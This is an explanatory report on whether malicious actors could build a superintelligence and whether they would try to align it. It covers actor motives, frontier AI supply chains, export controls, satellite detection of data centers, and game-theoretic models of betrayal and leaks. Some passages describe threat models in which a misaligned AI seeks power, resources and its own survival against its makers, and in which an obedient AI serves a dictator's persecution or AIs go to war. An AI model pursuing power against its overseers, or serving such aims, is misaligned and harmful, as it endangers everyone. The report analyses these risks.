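# Could malicious actors build superintelligence, and would they align it?

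## What is being claimed, and who counts as a bad actor?

Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who worry about it usually fear either that someone might misuse it or that it might go wrong in the hands of people who mean well. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, a short introduction on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with fire. Someone can burn down a village on purpose, and a fire that nobody meant to spread can destroy a whole city.

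In this report, a bad actor is a person, group or state that would use AI to dominate or harm others. Such an actor intends harm and might also lose control of what it makes. One argument for worrying less is that bad actors could not build a superintelligence at all. Another is that a selfish bad actor who did build one would at least try to keep it under control, for its own sake.

### The two arguments

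Call the first one the coordination argument.

1. Building superintelligence takes the cooperation of very many people.
2. Malicious aims repel most potential helpers, and the helpers they do attract tend to betray one another.
3. So a group with malicious aims cannot gather enough people and hold them together.
4. So malicious groups will not build superintelligence.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar point about powerful technology in general in The Technium's *Myth of the Lone Villain*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also makes a claim like premise 2 in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, though his main topic is whether high intelligence can go with any goal. He argues that the Allies won the Second World War partly because the more moral side attracted the smarter and more thoughtful people, while the academics who became Nazis were mostly second-rate. He allows for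 exceptions (the physicists Heisenberg and Jordan). Even if he is right about the war, a side that attracts fewer of the best people may still attract enough of them.

Premise 2 makes claims about two kinds of people. Decent people who learn the project's purpose will refuse, leave or report it. People who don't mind the purpose will tend to defect, meaning they break their agreements for their own gain by leaking, stealing or seizing the prize. The argument needs both claims, because if only decent people were a problem, the project could hire callous ones.

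The argument also depends on the helpers knowing what they are helping with. Witting collaborators know the harmful purpose, while unwitting ones supply labour, goods or money without knowing it, and so cannot be repelled by it. Premise 1 therefore depends on how many people would have to know the purpose, which may be much smaller than the number who do some of the work. The conclusion is also only about building superintelligence, so it does not cover a group that steals a finished system.

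The survival argument starts from the actor's fears.

1. A misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, would threaten its maker along with everybody else.
2. Selfish actors want to survive and to rule.
3. So selfish actors have a strong reason to align any superintelligence they build.
4. So they will try to align it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the usual case for premise 1. More power, more resources and a better chance of survival will help an AI reach almost any goal, and an AI whose values fit badly with those of its programmers could pursue goals "that no human being desires". Such an AI would have no particular reason to spare the person who paid for it. How likely this is remains open. The paper cites Rose Hadshar, who concluded from a 2023 review of the evidence that one could not be extremely confident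 either that AI of this kind poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

The step from 3 to 4 is weaker than it looks, because people act on a reason only if they recognize it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a bad actor who gives AI agents ambitious goals and supervises them too little, since agents get more done when nobody restricts them. That actor may be entirely selfish and still create an AI that seeks power for itself. The conclusion is also only that bad actors would try to align their AI, not that they would succeed.

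### Aligned with whom?

Suppose a dictator tells a perfectly obedient AI to find everyone who might one day oppose him. The AI works out what he means by "oppose", asks him when the order is unclear, reports its mistakes, and stops as soon as he tells it to. It has intent alignment, because it tries to do what the people controlling it want, whatever that is. It lacks value alignment, because it does not aim at what is good for people in general. Engineering it to follow the dictator's wishes more faithfully would not protect the people he is looking for, and would help the AI find them sooner.

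Now suppose the AI refuses and warns them. That looks much more like value alignment, but from the dictator's perspective the AI is misaligned, because it is pursuing a goal he never intended. So "misaligned" by itself means only that an AI has departed from its developer's wishes, and whether that is bad for the rest of us depends on the developer.

The survival argument is only about intent alignment. A selfish actor wants an AI that obeys *him*, so the claim that even villains will want aligned AI is less reassuring than it sounds. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says that "an AI aligned with Stalin probably won't usher in utopia". *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) includes the "bad principal problem" in its list of ways that alignment work can add to risk (a principal is the party an agent acts for). Nielsen (2025) goes further in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks the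 basic danger is the power that superintelligence will confer, whether or not any system goes rogue, and that much well-meant alignment work speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities.

### Sorting bad actors by motive

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which AI kills all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended the killing: a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. Richard Ngo's talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* points out that policy conclusions depend heavily on the actor's position. Someone worried about terrorists making bioweapons would find openly released AI alarming. But a military will have the AI anyway, so someone worried about militaries might want open release to give defenders access too.

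Motive matters most for the two arguments, though, because the coordination argument depends on what helpers think of the actor's aim, and the survival argument depends on whether the actor wants to survive. *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven kinds of people and organisations that might create a malevolent AI on purpose, including militaries, corporations, doomsday cults, and even safety researchers who want to secure their own funding. The list mixes positions with motives, but most of it fits under the headings below.

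The **self-interested power-seeker** wants money, office or rule over everyone, and harms people who are in the way. Most of the governments, corporations and criminals on the 2016 list are of this type. So is King Leopold, whose atrocities in the Congo *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes mainly to greed. The survival argument fits this actor best, because he knows he has a great deal to lose.

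The **ideologue** harms people because he believes his doctrine requires it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a "fanatical triad": absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, though it describes the judgments behind this classification as debatable. An ideologue may be ready to die, as kamikaze pilots were, but he still wants the cause to win. A superintelligence with no interest in the cause would be a defeat, so he has a reason to want alignment that doesn't depend on his own survival. He also complicates the coordination argument, because although fanatics struggle to assemble broad coalitions, they can attract fervent mass followings of people who believe the aim is righteous rather than malicious.

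*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* distinguishes **sadists**, who may take intrinsic pleasure in inflicting suffering, from fanatics, who may believe that inflicting it on wrongdoers is morally good. A sadist needs living victims and control over what happens to them, and a runaway AI would probably give him neither. The fanatics' attitude is not rare. In a survey of 1,084 people reported in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, 11–14% of respondents in the US, the UK and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, agreed that if hell did not exist we should create it to punish evil people forever, and gave matching answers to two further questions about how long the punishment should last and how many people deserve it. The national figures are rough because the sample was spread over at least six countries.

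Some bad actors **want everyone dead** and are willing to die too. Pistono and Yampolskiy list doomsday cults and people seeking "suicide by AI". Premise 2 of the survival argument is false of such people. They might still prefer an obedient AI, since a disobedient one could leave survivors, but fear for their own lives will not make them careful. Their incompetence may have protected the world so far. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggests that the ability to kill on a huge scale and the wish to do it may be negatively correlated, since somebody who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined character and a promising career to lose. He fears that AI will break this link by giving a "disturbed loner" the skill of an expert.

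The **reckless developer**, included here for contrast, wishes nobody ill, but he wants to finish first and doesn't worry about what his AI will do. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander calls him Dr. Amoral. His lack of worry gives him an edge over the careful Dr. Good, who spends years on testing. Dr. Amoral isn't a bad actor by the definition above, and neither argument applies to him, because he has no malicious aim to drive helpers away and doesn't feel the fear that is supposed to make a selfish actor careful.

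Real people mix these motives. Hitler was an ideologue, but he also had the hangings of the men who plotted against him in 1944 filmed, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he watched the film repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann (2020) give this example in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, where they focus on personality traits instead of motives. They call people "malevolent" if they have highly elevated levels of at least some of the traits known in psychology as the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness, boldness, lack of guilt) and sadism. The traits come in degrees and tend to occur together.

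Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous malevolent people are those with good impulse control, who understand that they must hide their malevolence. Many dictators passed themselves off as selfless visionaries, and helpers can't object to an aim that their leader hides from them. Althaus and Baumann also expect malevolent people to take more risks, ignore warning signs and skip precautions, which would make a misaligned AI more likely. If they are right, the survival argument overestimates how careful malevolent people would be. They acknowledge that historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm, and they call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broad risks such as war and extremism "fairly weak".

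### Who has to cooperate with whom

"Cooperation" means at least three things in this debate, and people slide between them.

The coordination argument is only about cooperation among the people who build the AI. These engineers, managers, funders and suppliers have to work together and not betray one another. Cooperation between the AI and its controller is a different kind, and is the same thing as intent alignment. A third kind is cooperation between AIs that belong to different owners, which might make bargains, keep them, and not attack one another.

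Any of these can fail while the others hold. A devoted team can build an AI that ignores all of them. A thief working alone can end up with an AI that obeys him completely. Two dictators can each have a loyal staff and an obedient AI, and the AIs can go to war because they are obedient. Althaus and Baumann have a similar worry to this last case, that AI systems might adopt a malevolent person's readiness to make threats and carry them out, or his reluctance to compromise.

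Sam Altman offered a hope of the third sort when he and Elon Musk announced OpenAI in 2015. In an interview that Slate Star Codex quotes, he was asked whether open AI research would empower a Dr. Evil, and he answered that "many, many AIs" would work to stop the occasional bad actor. That would require AIs with different owners to work toward the same goal. Whether Dr. Evil's staff and his AI would stay loyal to him are separate questions.

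### Four cases

Leaving motives aside, a bad actor either can or cannot build a superintelligence, and either does or does not want it aligned with itself.

| | Wants it aligned with itself | Does not want it aligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Can build it** | Everyone else lives on the bad actor's terms if the alignment works, and under an AI that nobody controls if it fails. | Everyone, the maker included, is at the mercy of whatever the AI happens to pursue. |
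| **Cannot build it** | Everyone else must guard the systems that others build, because the bad actor will want to steal one or take charge of it. | Everyone else faces attacks with weaker AI, and attempts to sabotage or set loose a system that others built. |

If the coordination argument is sound, the upper row is empty, at least for malicious groups. If the survival argument is sound, selfish actors belong in the left-hand column. People who have thought about which of the upper cells the rest of the world should fear more disagree sharply, and neither argument settles the question. Alexander wrote in 2015 that the right response to Dr. Evil using a superintelligence would be to "cry tears of joy", because anyone having usable control over it would be "so much more than we have any right to expect". He was comparing Dr. Evil with human extinction. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*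 also considers futures full of deliberate suffering and reaches the opposite conclusion, that the worst outcomes may come from an AI that does exactly what a fanatic wants.

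## How many people and firms does it take to build a frontier AI system?

The coordination argument starts from the claim that building superintelligence requires very many people to cooperate. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so the closest test case is a frontier AI system, one of the most capable models of its day. Hundreds of thousands of people contribute to one in some way, but most work for suppliers and rarely learn what customers want the goods for.

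### The developers

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, including salespeople and lawyers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Anthropic has committed to buy $637 billion of computing, according to Fried's *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026), or about $120 million per employee. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026).

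Much smaller teams have built strong models. The Chinese lab DeepSeek named roughly 200 contributors in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a December 2024 model that came close to the best American ones. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they went public. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses these disclosures to compare them with OpenAI. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development and Z.ai spent $216 million, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024.

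At all three companies, the final training run, which produces the model that customers use, took a minority of that money: about 10% at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models the companies never released. A latecomer who already knows what works could in principle skip much of this, which would raise the final run's share. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. According to Anthropic, MiniMax also got help by extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude to learn from.

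So a few hundred people can build systems that trail the frontier, partly because thousands of others did the work before them. This is somewhat reassuring if the danger is that malicious actors reach superintelligence first, but much less so if a copy they made a year later would also be dangerous.

### The machines they need

The largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Developers don't always publish such figures, so a larger run may well exist. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg estimates from Epoch's data that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

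These runs happen in very large data centers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest by power in November 2026 was the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The largest by computing power was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that it has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit) and cost $35.8 billion.

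Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if trends up to early 2025 continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. Better algorithms could lower these requirements, and nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would take.

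### The supply chain, step by step

Making an AI chip requires a machine that prints circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, using extreme ultraviolet light, and it depends on the German company Zeiss for their mirrors. Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to make most of the world's leading AI chips. Samsung and Intel have comparable technology but make far fewer of these chips.

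A finished processor is of little use without high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. Nvidia designs most AI processors, though Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design their own.

Someone also has to build the data center. At Colossus 2, workers began clearing land in February 2025, the first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia processors came on in October, and the site reached 946 megawatts in June 2026. Sixteen months is quick, and it was possible partly because the company installed its own gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. It put them just across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests it may have done so because approval would come sooner there.

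| Step | Firms able to do it at the frontier | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | One (ASML) for the finest circuits | Over 40,000 |
| Chip fabrication | One dominant (TSMC), two others close | Over 80,000 at TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three | Tens of thousands at each |
| Chip design | Roughly five to ten | Over 30,000 at Nvidia |
| Data center construction | Dozens of contractors, perhaps ten customers at the largest scale | Thousands on a large site |
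| Electricity | Many utilities, three main makers of large gas turbines | Tens of thousands or more at each turbine maker |
| Training the model | About five with the largest computing fleets, more a step behind | From about 200 (DeepSeek's contributors) to 5,300 (Anthropic) |

The staff figures are rounded and cover whole companies, and most of these employees work on phones, cars and other customers' orders. Even so, the firms that make the machines, chips and memory a frontier developer needs employ well over 200,000 people in total. If "cooperation" includes all of them, the first premise of the coordination argument is plainly true of today's systems.

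### Who would have to know?

The size of the supply chain doesn't help the argument much, because hardly any of these people would learn of a harmful aim. An ASML engineer in Veldhoven doesn't know which chips a machine will print, let alone what somebody will train on them three years later. She isn't really being deceived, because her job never involved asking how the chips would be used. Nearly everyone in the table is an unwitting collaborator like her, and the developer gets their cooperation by paying market prices.

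Developers don't need to own their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains. These companies know roughly how much computing a developer uses, but they may not know what the developer is training its model to do.

A project's purpose is harder to hide from the developer's own staff, because the people who train and test a model see what it does. How many of them would have to know the purpose depends on how the project is organised, and nobody has measured it. The ranges below are guesses for three kinds of project.

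| Who must know | Aim hidden inside an ordinary developer | Small lab set up for the purpose | Openly harmful state programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who set the aim | 2–10 | 5–20 | 20–200 |
| People who train and test the AI's goals | 5–50 | 50–300 | 500–5,000 |
| Security staff and people who will use the AI | 3–40 | 20–100 | 500–5,000 |
| Total | 10–100 | about 75–400 | about 1,000–10,000 |

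The first column covers the case in which a small team can set the model's goals late in training while everyone else believes the official story. The second covers a lab of about DeepSeek's size in which most people close to the model work out what it is for. The upper figures in the third column are for a case in which the entire staff of a developer the size of Anthropic knows what the model is for, along with a similar number of officials and soldiers.

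The lowest estimate is the least reliable. If the developer's ordinary testers would notice a problem with the model, the conspirators would have to recruit, remove or fool them, which would bring the first column's estimate closer to the second's. But a group that downloads an open-weight model, steals model weights or uses AI systems in place of staff might need fewer people than any column shows.

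It seems plausible that a handful of leaders could set the direction. Anthropic's arrangements show how concentrated formal control can be in an ordinary company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders, while a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. The trust is meant to check the people in charge, so a malicious founder would presumably not set one up.

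Even the top of the range, 10,000 knowing participants, is small compared with the hundreds of thousands of people in the supply chain. The coordination argument works only if a group of 10 to 10,000 people, all of whom accept a harmful aim, would break up.

### Where refusal can bind

People who unknowingly supply a project can still stop it if someone tells their employer not to sell. The clearest case is the American export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI, examines the controls' effects by looking at one of the largest AI data centers in China, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia.

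They bought satellite photographs and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, because the heat removed from a building is a good guide to the power it uses. They then used Huawei's estimated chip sales to work out which chips probably filled the racks. They estimated that Horinger has about 113,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power. Horinger would have about 3% of Colossus 2's computing power at the bottom of the interval and about 13% at the top.

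Neither a shortage of electricity nor a simple shortage of money explains this. China has plenty of electricity, but it can't buy the best chips, so it pays more for worse ones and can't get enough of those either. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $32,000 at Colossus 2. Horinger also needs about two and a half times as much power for the same computing. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

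Memory is the tightest constraint for now. In a study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply for 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese chips also run on software that Epoch AI calls "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", so developers lose some of the computing power they have.

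But a site like Horinger is still large enough to train a serious model. If a developer used the whole site for one run and got 30% of the chips' theoretical speed, which is fairly ordinary, it could repeat the Grok 4 run in four to eight months, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Colossus 2 would take nine to eighteen days to do the same run. Cottier and Bye name two other sites in China that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

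The controls also last only as long as governments want them to. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if China could import three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, it would gain an amount of computing power that its own chipmakers couldn't match before 2028 or 2029. Chips keep working after delivery, so a government that relaxed the rules for a year couldn't undo the effect by tightening them again.

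These controls don't depend on anyone's motives, which matters for the coordination argument. They apply to a Chinese hospital chain as well as to a weapons programme, and nobody at ASML has to judge the buyer's intentions. They are therefore effective against a whole country, but they do nothing to stop a malicious actor who is allowed to buy.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests two ways in which outsiders might also restrain the permitted developers. A government can watch a private company on its own territory and take it over if it grows too powerful. If the government itself leads the race, other countries could threaten to withhold essential parts for chip-making unless it shares the model weights. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan do have supplies they could withhold, but it is hard to say whether they would do so in a crisis, against a state that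 might also be their military protector.

Individual companies can also refuse, as Anthropic did in a dispute with the US Department of Defense in early 2026. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop two exceptions from its terms, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department argued that the law, not a vendor, should determine how the military uses what it buys. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

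Within hours, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to provide models for the department's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, so by his account OpenAI did not simply accept what Anthropic had turned down. The case doesn't imply that either party was a bad actor, but it suggests that a refusal does little to stop a buyer when several firms can supply the same thing. A refusal by ASML would have more effect, because its customers have no other supplier.

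Companies that rent out computing fall somewhere in between. Fried reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX up to $3.1 billion a month for computing, and that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Losing that much capacity would hurt any developer, and few other providers could replace it quickly. But a provider also has a strong financial reason to keep a customer that pays this much.

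Terms of service only help if the supplier notices a breach. Anthropic said in its filing that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms. Some outside experts think much of this came from rivals copying its models, which is far less serious than mass murder, but these customers evidently used the service a good deal before anyone stopped them.

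### Could a project this size stay hidden?

Most researchers who have looked at the question think a very large data center can't be hidden. Epoch AI's analysts, for example, have dated photographs of the Horinger site going back to October 2023, when the land was being cleared. They judged that one building had begun operating because coloured smears in the image showed that its cooling fans were turning, and because cars had appeared out front. Epoch AI combines such pictures with news reports, permits, company statements and social media posts. If a small research group can do this with commercial images, intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

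Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that rival states could watch a superintelligence project's energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers, and would probably realise when it was getting close. Staff can also make mistakes, take bribes, give in to blackmail or leak out of conviction, and secrets leaked even from the Manhattan Project. A project can isolate its computers and keep its staff under close surveillance, but Katzke and Futerman point out that this costs money, may put off the best researchers, and concentrates everything in one place that an enemy could attack.

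Their argument is strongest for the biggest sites, and they acknowledge in a footnote that it would weaken if developers could spread training over many places or needed much less computing. Epoch's list has a similar gap, since data centers below about 100 megawatts are harder to find. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 100 megawatts would run the equivalent of about 117,000 H100s, more than Epoch's central estimate for Horinger. A country or company with access to Nvidia's best chips might therefore fit as much computing power as Horinger has into a building that outsiders would struggle to notice, though it would still have to buy the chips.

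Photographs also don't show what computing power is used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without rules requiring sellers to identify their customers, similar to the "know your customer" rules for banks. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI development, so a large order of chips doesn't by itself indicate that the buyer is building a frontier model, let alone a malicious one.

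A malicious actor with a respectable company could build a frontier AI system openly. The address and power supply of the Colossus 2 data center are public, and at least three companies' work runs there. Analysts can count the fans on its roof in satellite images, but only someone close to the training could say what the developers were teaching their model to do.

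## Why might malicious groups fail to cooperate at large scale?

Kevin Kelly gives the plainest case that they would. In his essay on lone villains, which he posted on The Technium in 2012 and later updated for AI, he argues that killing many people at once is complicated and so takes a lot of cooperation. The more people a project needs, he thinks, the more resistance it will meet. (He expects that if AI could replace a villain's helpers, it could also help everyone else to stop him.)

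Kelly claims that the power of an individual to kill others has not increased over time, and he calls this a theorem. Weapons experts told him that one person acting alone could kill several hundred people. He suspects that something similar holds for teams. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, or roughly 150 each. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and its two bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000, or about one to three per worker.

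These figures don't establish a law. The two team ratios differ by a factor of 50 to 200, and much of the gap comes from how Kelly counted. For the hijackings he counted only the men on the planes, but for the bombs he counted everyone on the payroll. About two dozen airmen flew the two planes that dropped the bombs, and counting only them gives at least 4,000 deaths per airman. Kelly acknowledges that it is hard to say where a team ends and that the hijackers' ratio would fall if he included al-Qaeda's leaders and supporters. He also suspects that the ratio has been dropping in war, but he hasn't calculated it.

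Even a steady ratio of deaths to workers wouldn't be reassuring, since a project that killed only about one person per worker still destroyed two cities. The record of past weapons also can't rule out a new one that breaks the pattern.

Kelly's claim about resistance doesn't depend on the ratio, but his own example counts against it, because 130,000 people worked on the most destructive weapon of its time. He could fairly reply that most of them didn't know what they were building, and that many of those who did believed they were racing Hitler. But that means a project's size alone doesn't produce resistance.

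### Getting people to join

If a project needed 100 people who knew and accepted its harmful aim, and one in twenty qualified people would agree to join, its recruiters would have to approach about 2,000 people. About 1,900 of them would learn of the project and refuse, and any one of those could tell a journalist. A plainly malicious project that recruited openly would probably fail long before it had a team.

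Recruiters can avoid this by sounding people out slowly, or by describing the aim more favourably. They may believe the favourable description themselves, because few people who take part in something harmful think of themselves as malicious. An engineer who helps his government get superintelligence before its enemies will probably think of his work as defence, whatever the head of government has planned.

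People can even do serious harm in the open. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed African-American men with syphilis and kept withholding treatment after doctors knew that penicillin would cure them. The patients didn't know what was going on, but other doctors could have, because the researchers published their work in medical journals, as Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* The study continued for about 25 years after penicillin became the cure, until Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, took his concerns to the press.

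High pay also helps a malicious project, since it gives people a reason not to ask questions. But good AI researchers already get high offers from respectable companies, so the project would have to outbid those companies or make do with people they wouldn't hire.

### Betrayal

People who don't mind a harmful aim may still cheat one another. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two leaders of a project each decide every month whether to keep their agreement or break it, for example by selling secrets or stealing a copy of the model. If both keep it, each gets a reward of R = 3. If both break it, each gets P = 1. If only one breaks it, the traitor gets T = 5 and the victim gets S = 0. In any single month, breaking the agreement gives a leader more whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). So two selfish leaders both break it and get 1 each,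 when they could have had 3.

Repetition can rescue them. Suppose each leader keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, and never cooperates again after that. Let δ be the weight that a leader gives to next month compared with this one. It lies between 0 and 1, and one can read it as the chance that the partnership will last another month. Keeping the agreement for good is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

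Breaking it now brings in T once, and then P in every later month:

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Keeping it is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If betrayal pays 50 instead of 5, the threshold is 47/49, or about 0.96. In terms of time, the leaders have to expect the partnership to last at least two months in the first case and about two years in the second. If betrayal pays 5,000, they have to expect more than 200 years. (Once betrayal pays 50, the two might do better by taking turns to cheat each other, but somebody who has just lost a superintelligence to his partner is unlikely to get a turn.)

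Meeting the condition makes lasting loyalty possible but doesn't guarantee it. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled experiments from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. They used the data to predict behaviour in a game where the threshold is one third. Among players in their fifteenth game, about 20% would start by cooperating if the chance of another round was roughly 0.1, about 50% if it was 0.5, and about 81% if it was roughly 0.9. So even well above the threshold, some people cheat from the start. Players in their first game hardly responded to the odds, with cooperation rising only from 49% to 62%. Nobody has practice at sharing a superintelligence, so the leaders of a real project might behave more like these beginners, who were often loyal when, in theory, they should have cheated.

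The formula also applies to well-meaning partners. A large enough prize would tempt even two honest founders of an AI company to betray each other, but they have contracts that a court will enforce, and they probably care what happens to each other. A criminal can't sue his accomplice, and people who are willing to harm strangers may be more willing to harm their colleagues.

But a malicious leader can also keep people loyal by paying them more or frightening them. When betrayal yields 50, raising the reward for loyalty from 3 to 10 lowers the threshold from 0.96 to 0.82. If he catches half of all traitors before they can enjoy the 50, and punishes each one enough to leave them with a payoff of -44, betrayal yields 3 on average, the same as the original reward for loyalty.

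Shared belief can change the payoffs. A true believer may value the cause's victory more than anything he could steal, so the reward for cooperating (R) is higher than the temptation to cheat (T), and he has nothing to gain by cheating. This resembles a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and each prefers his share of the stag. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, rational players should have no trouble cooperating if one hunter acts first and the other can see what he did. Believers can still fall out over who should lead.

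### A prize that ends the game

All of this assumes that the partners will keep dealing with each other. Those dealings could end once one of them gets sole control of a superintelligence, because that partner may no longer need the others, and the others may have no way to retaliate.

If players know that there will be exactly ten rounds, they will both cheat in the tenth, because nobody can punish them afterwards. They know this will happen whatever they do in the ninth round, so they gain nothing by cooperating then and cheat in that round too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. The argument still works if the players all know only a maximum number of rounds, an observation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Kavka (1983).

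In a related game, the centipede, two players take turns removing one or two dollar bills from a stack, and the game ends as soon as someone takes two. If both always took one, they would share the whole stack, but by the same backward reasoning a rational first player takes two and leaves the rest. Members of a superintelligence project might be in a similar position. The AI becomes more valuable with every month they work together, but each of them may fear that a colleague will seize it first.

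The leader's promises have the same problem. David Hume described two farmers who could help each other with the harvest. "Your corn is ripe today; mine will be so tomorrow," one of them reasons, and since neither trusts the other to return the favour, both lose their crops. Engineers who build a superintelligence for a dictator are in the position of the farmer who helps first. He won't need them once he has it, so his promise to share power with them is not a credible commitment (one they have good reason to believe he will keep). He can pay them monthly while they work, but a salary doesn't protect them from what he might do with the AI later.

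Threats can unravel too. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes a chain store that faces possible competitors in one market after another. The store could start a price war to scare off later competitors, but a price war costs it more than sharing the market would. In the last market, no later competitors are left to scare, so the store will share. Everyone can foresee this, so the threat also fails in the market before that, and in all the earlier ones. A leader who loses by punishing traitors has the same problem. But some leaders enjoy punishing people, and one with an obedient superintelligence could do it and lose very little.

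Real people rarely reason backwards this far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that players in long games with a known end behave much like players who don't know when the end will come, except in the last few rounds. A little doubt about the other player may be enough to explain this. If each player thinks the other might always repay loyalty with loyalty, both can gain by acting that way until the end is near. Leaders can also make the model harder to seize, for instance by requiring several people to approve any copying of it.

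This reply seriously weakens the coordination argument, which depends on the group breaking up before it has built a superintelligence. If the members cooperate until they have almost built one and only then fight over it, one of them may well win control of it.

### Leaks

A group can also fail because someone talks. To estimate how soon that would happen, Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumed that each person who knows a secret has the same small chance p of exposing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough to end the conspiracy. If N people know, the chance that somebody leaks in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes used this as the yearly rate of failure, so the chance L of exposure within t years is

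L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

His main estimate of p is 4.09 in a million. At that value, a secret known to 5,000 people has a little under a 10% chance of exposure over five years. With 130,000 people, the size of the Manhattan Project, the chance reaches 81% in four years. The formula treats a probability as a rate, so the chance of exposure in the first year can't go above 63%, however many people know the secret. This barely changes the result for small groups, but ordinary compounding would give 88% instead of 81% in the larger case.

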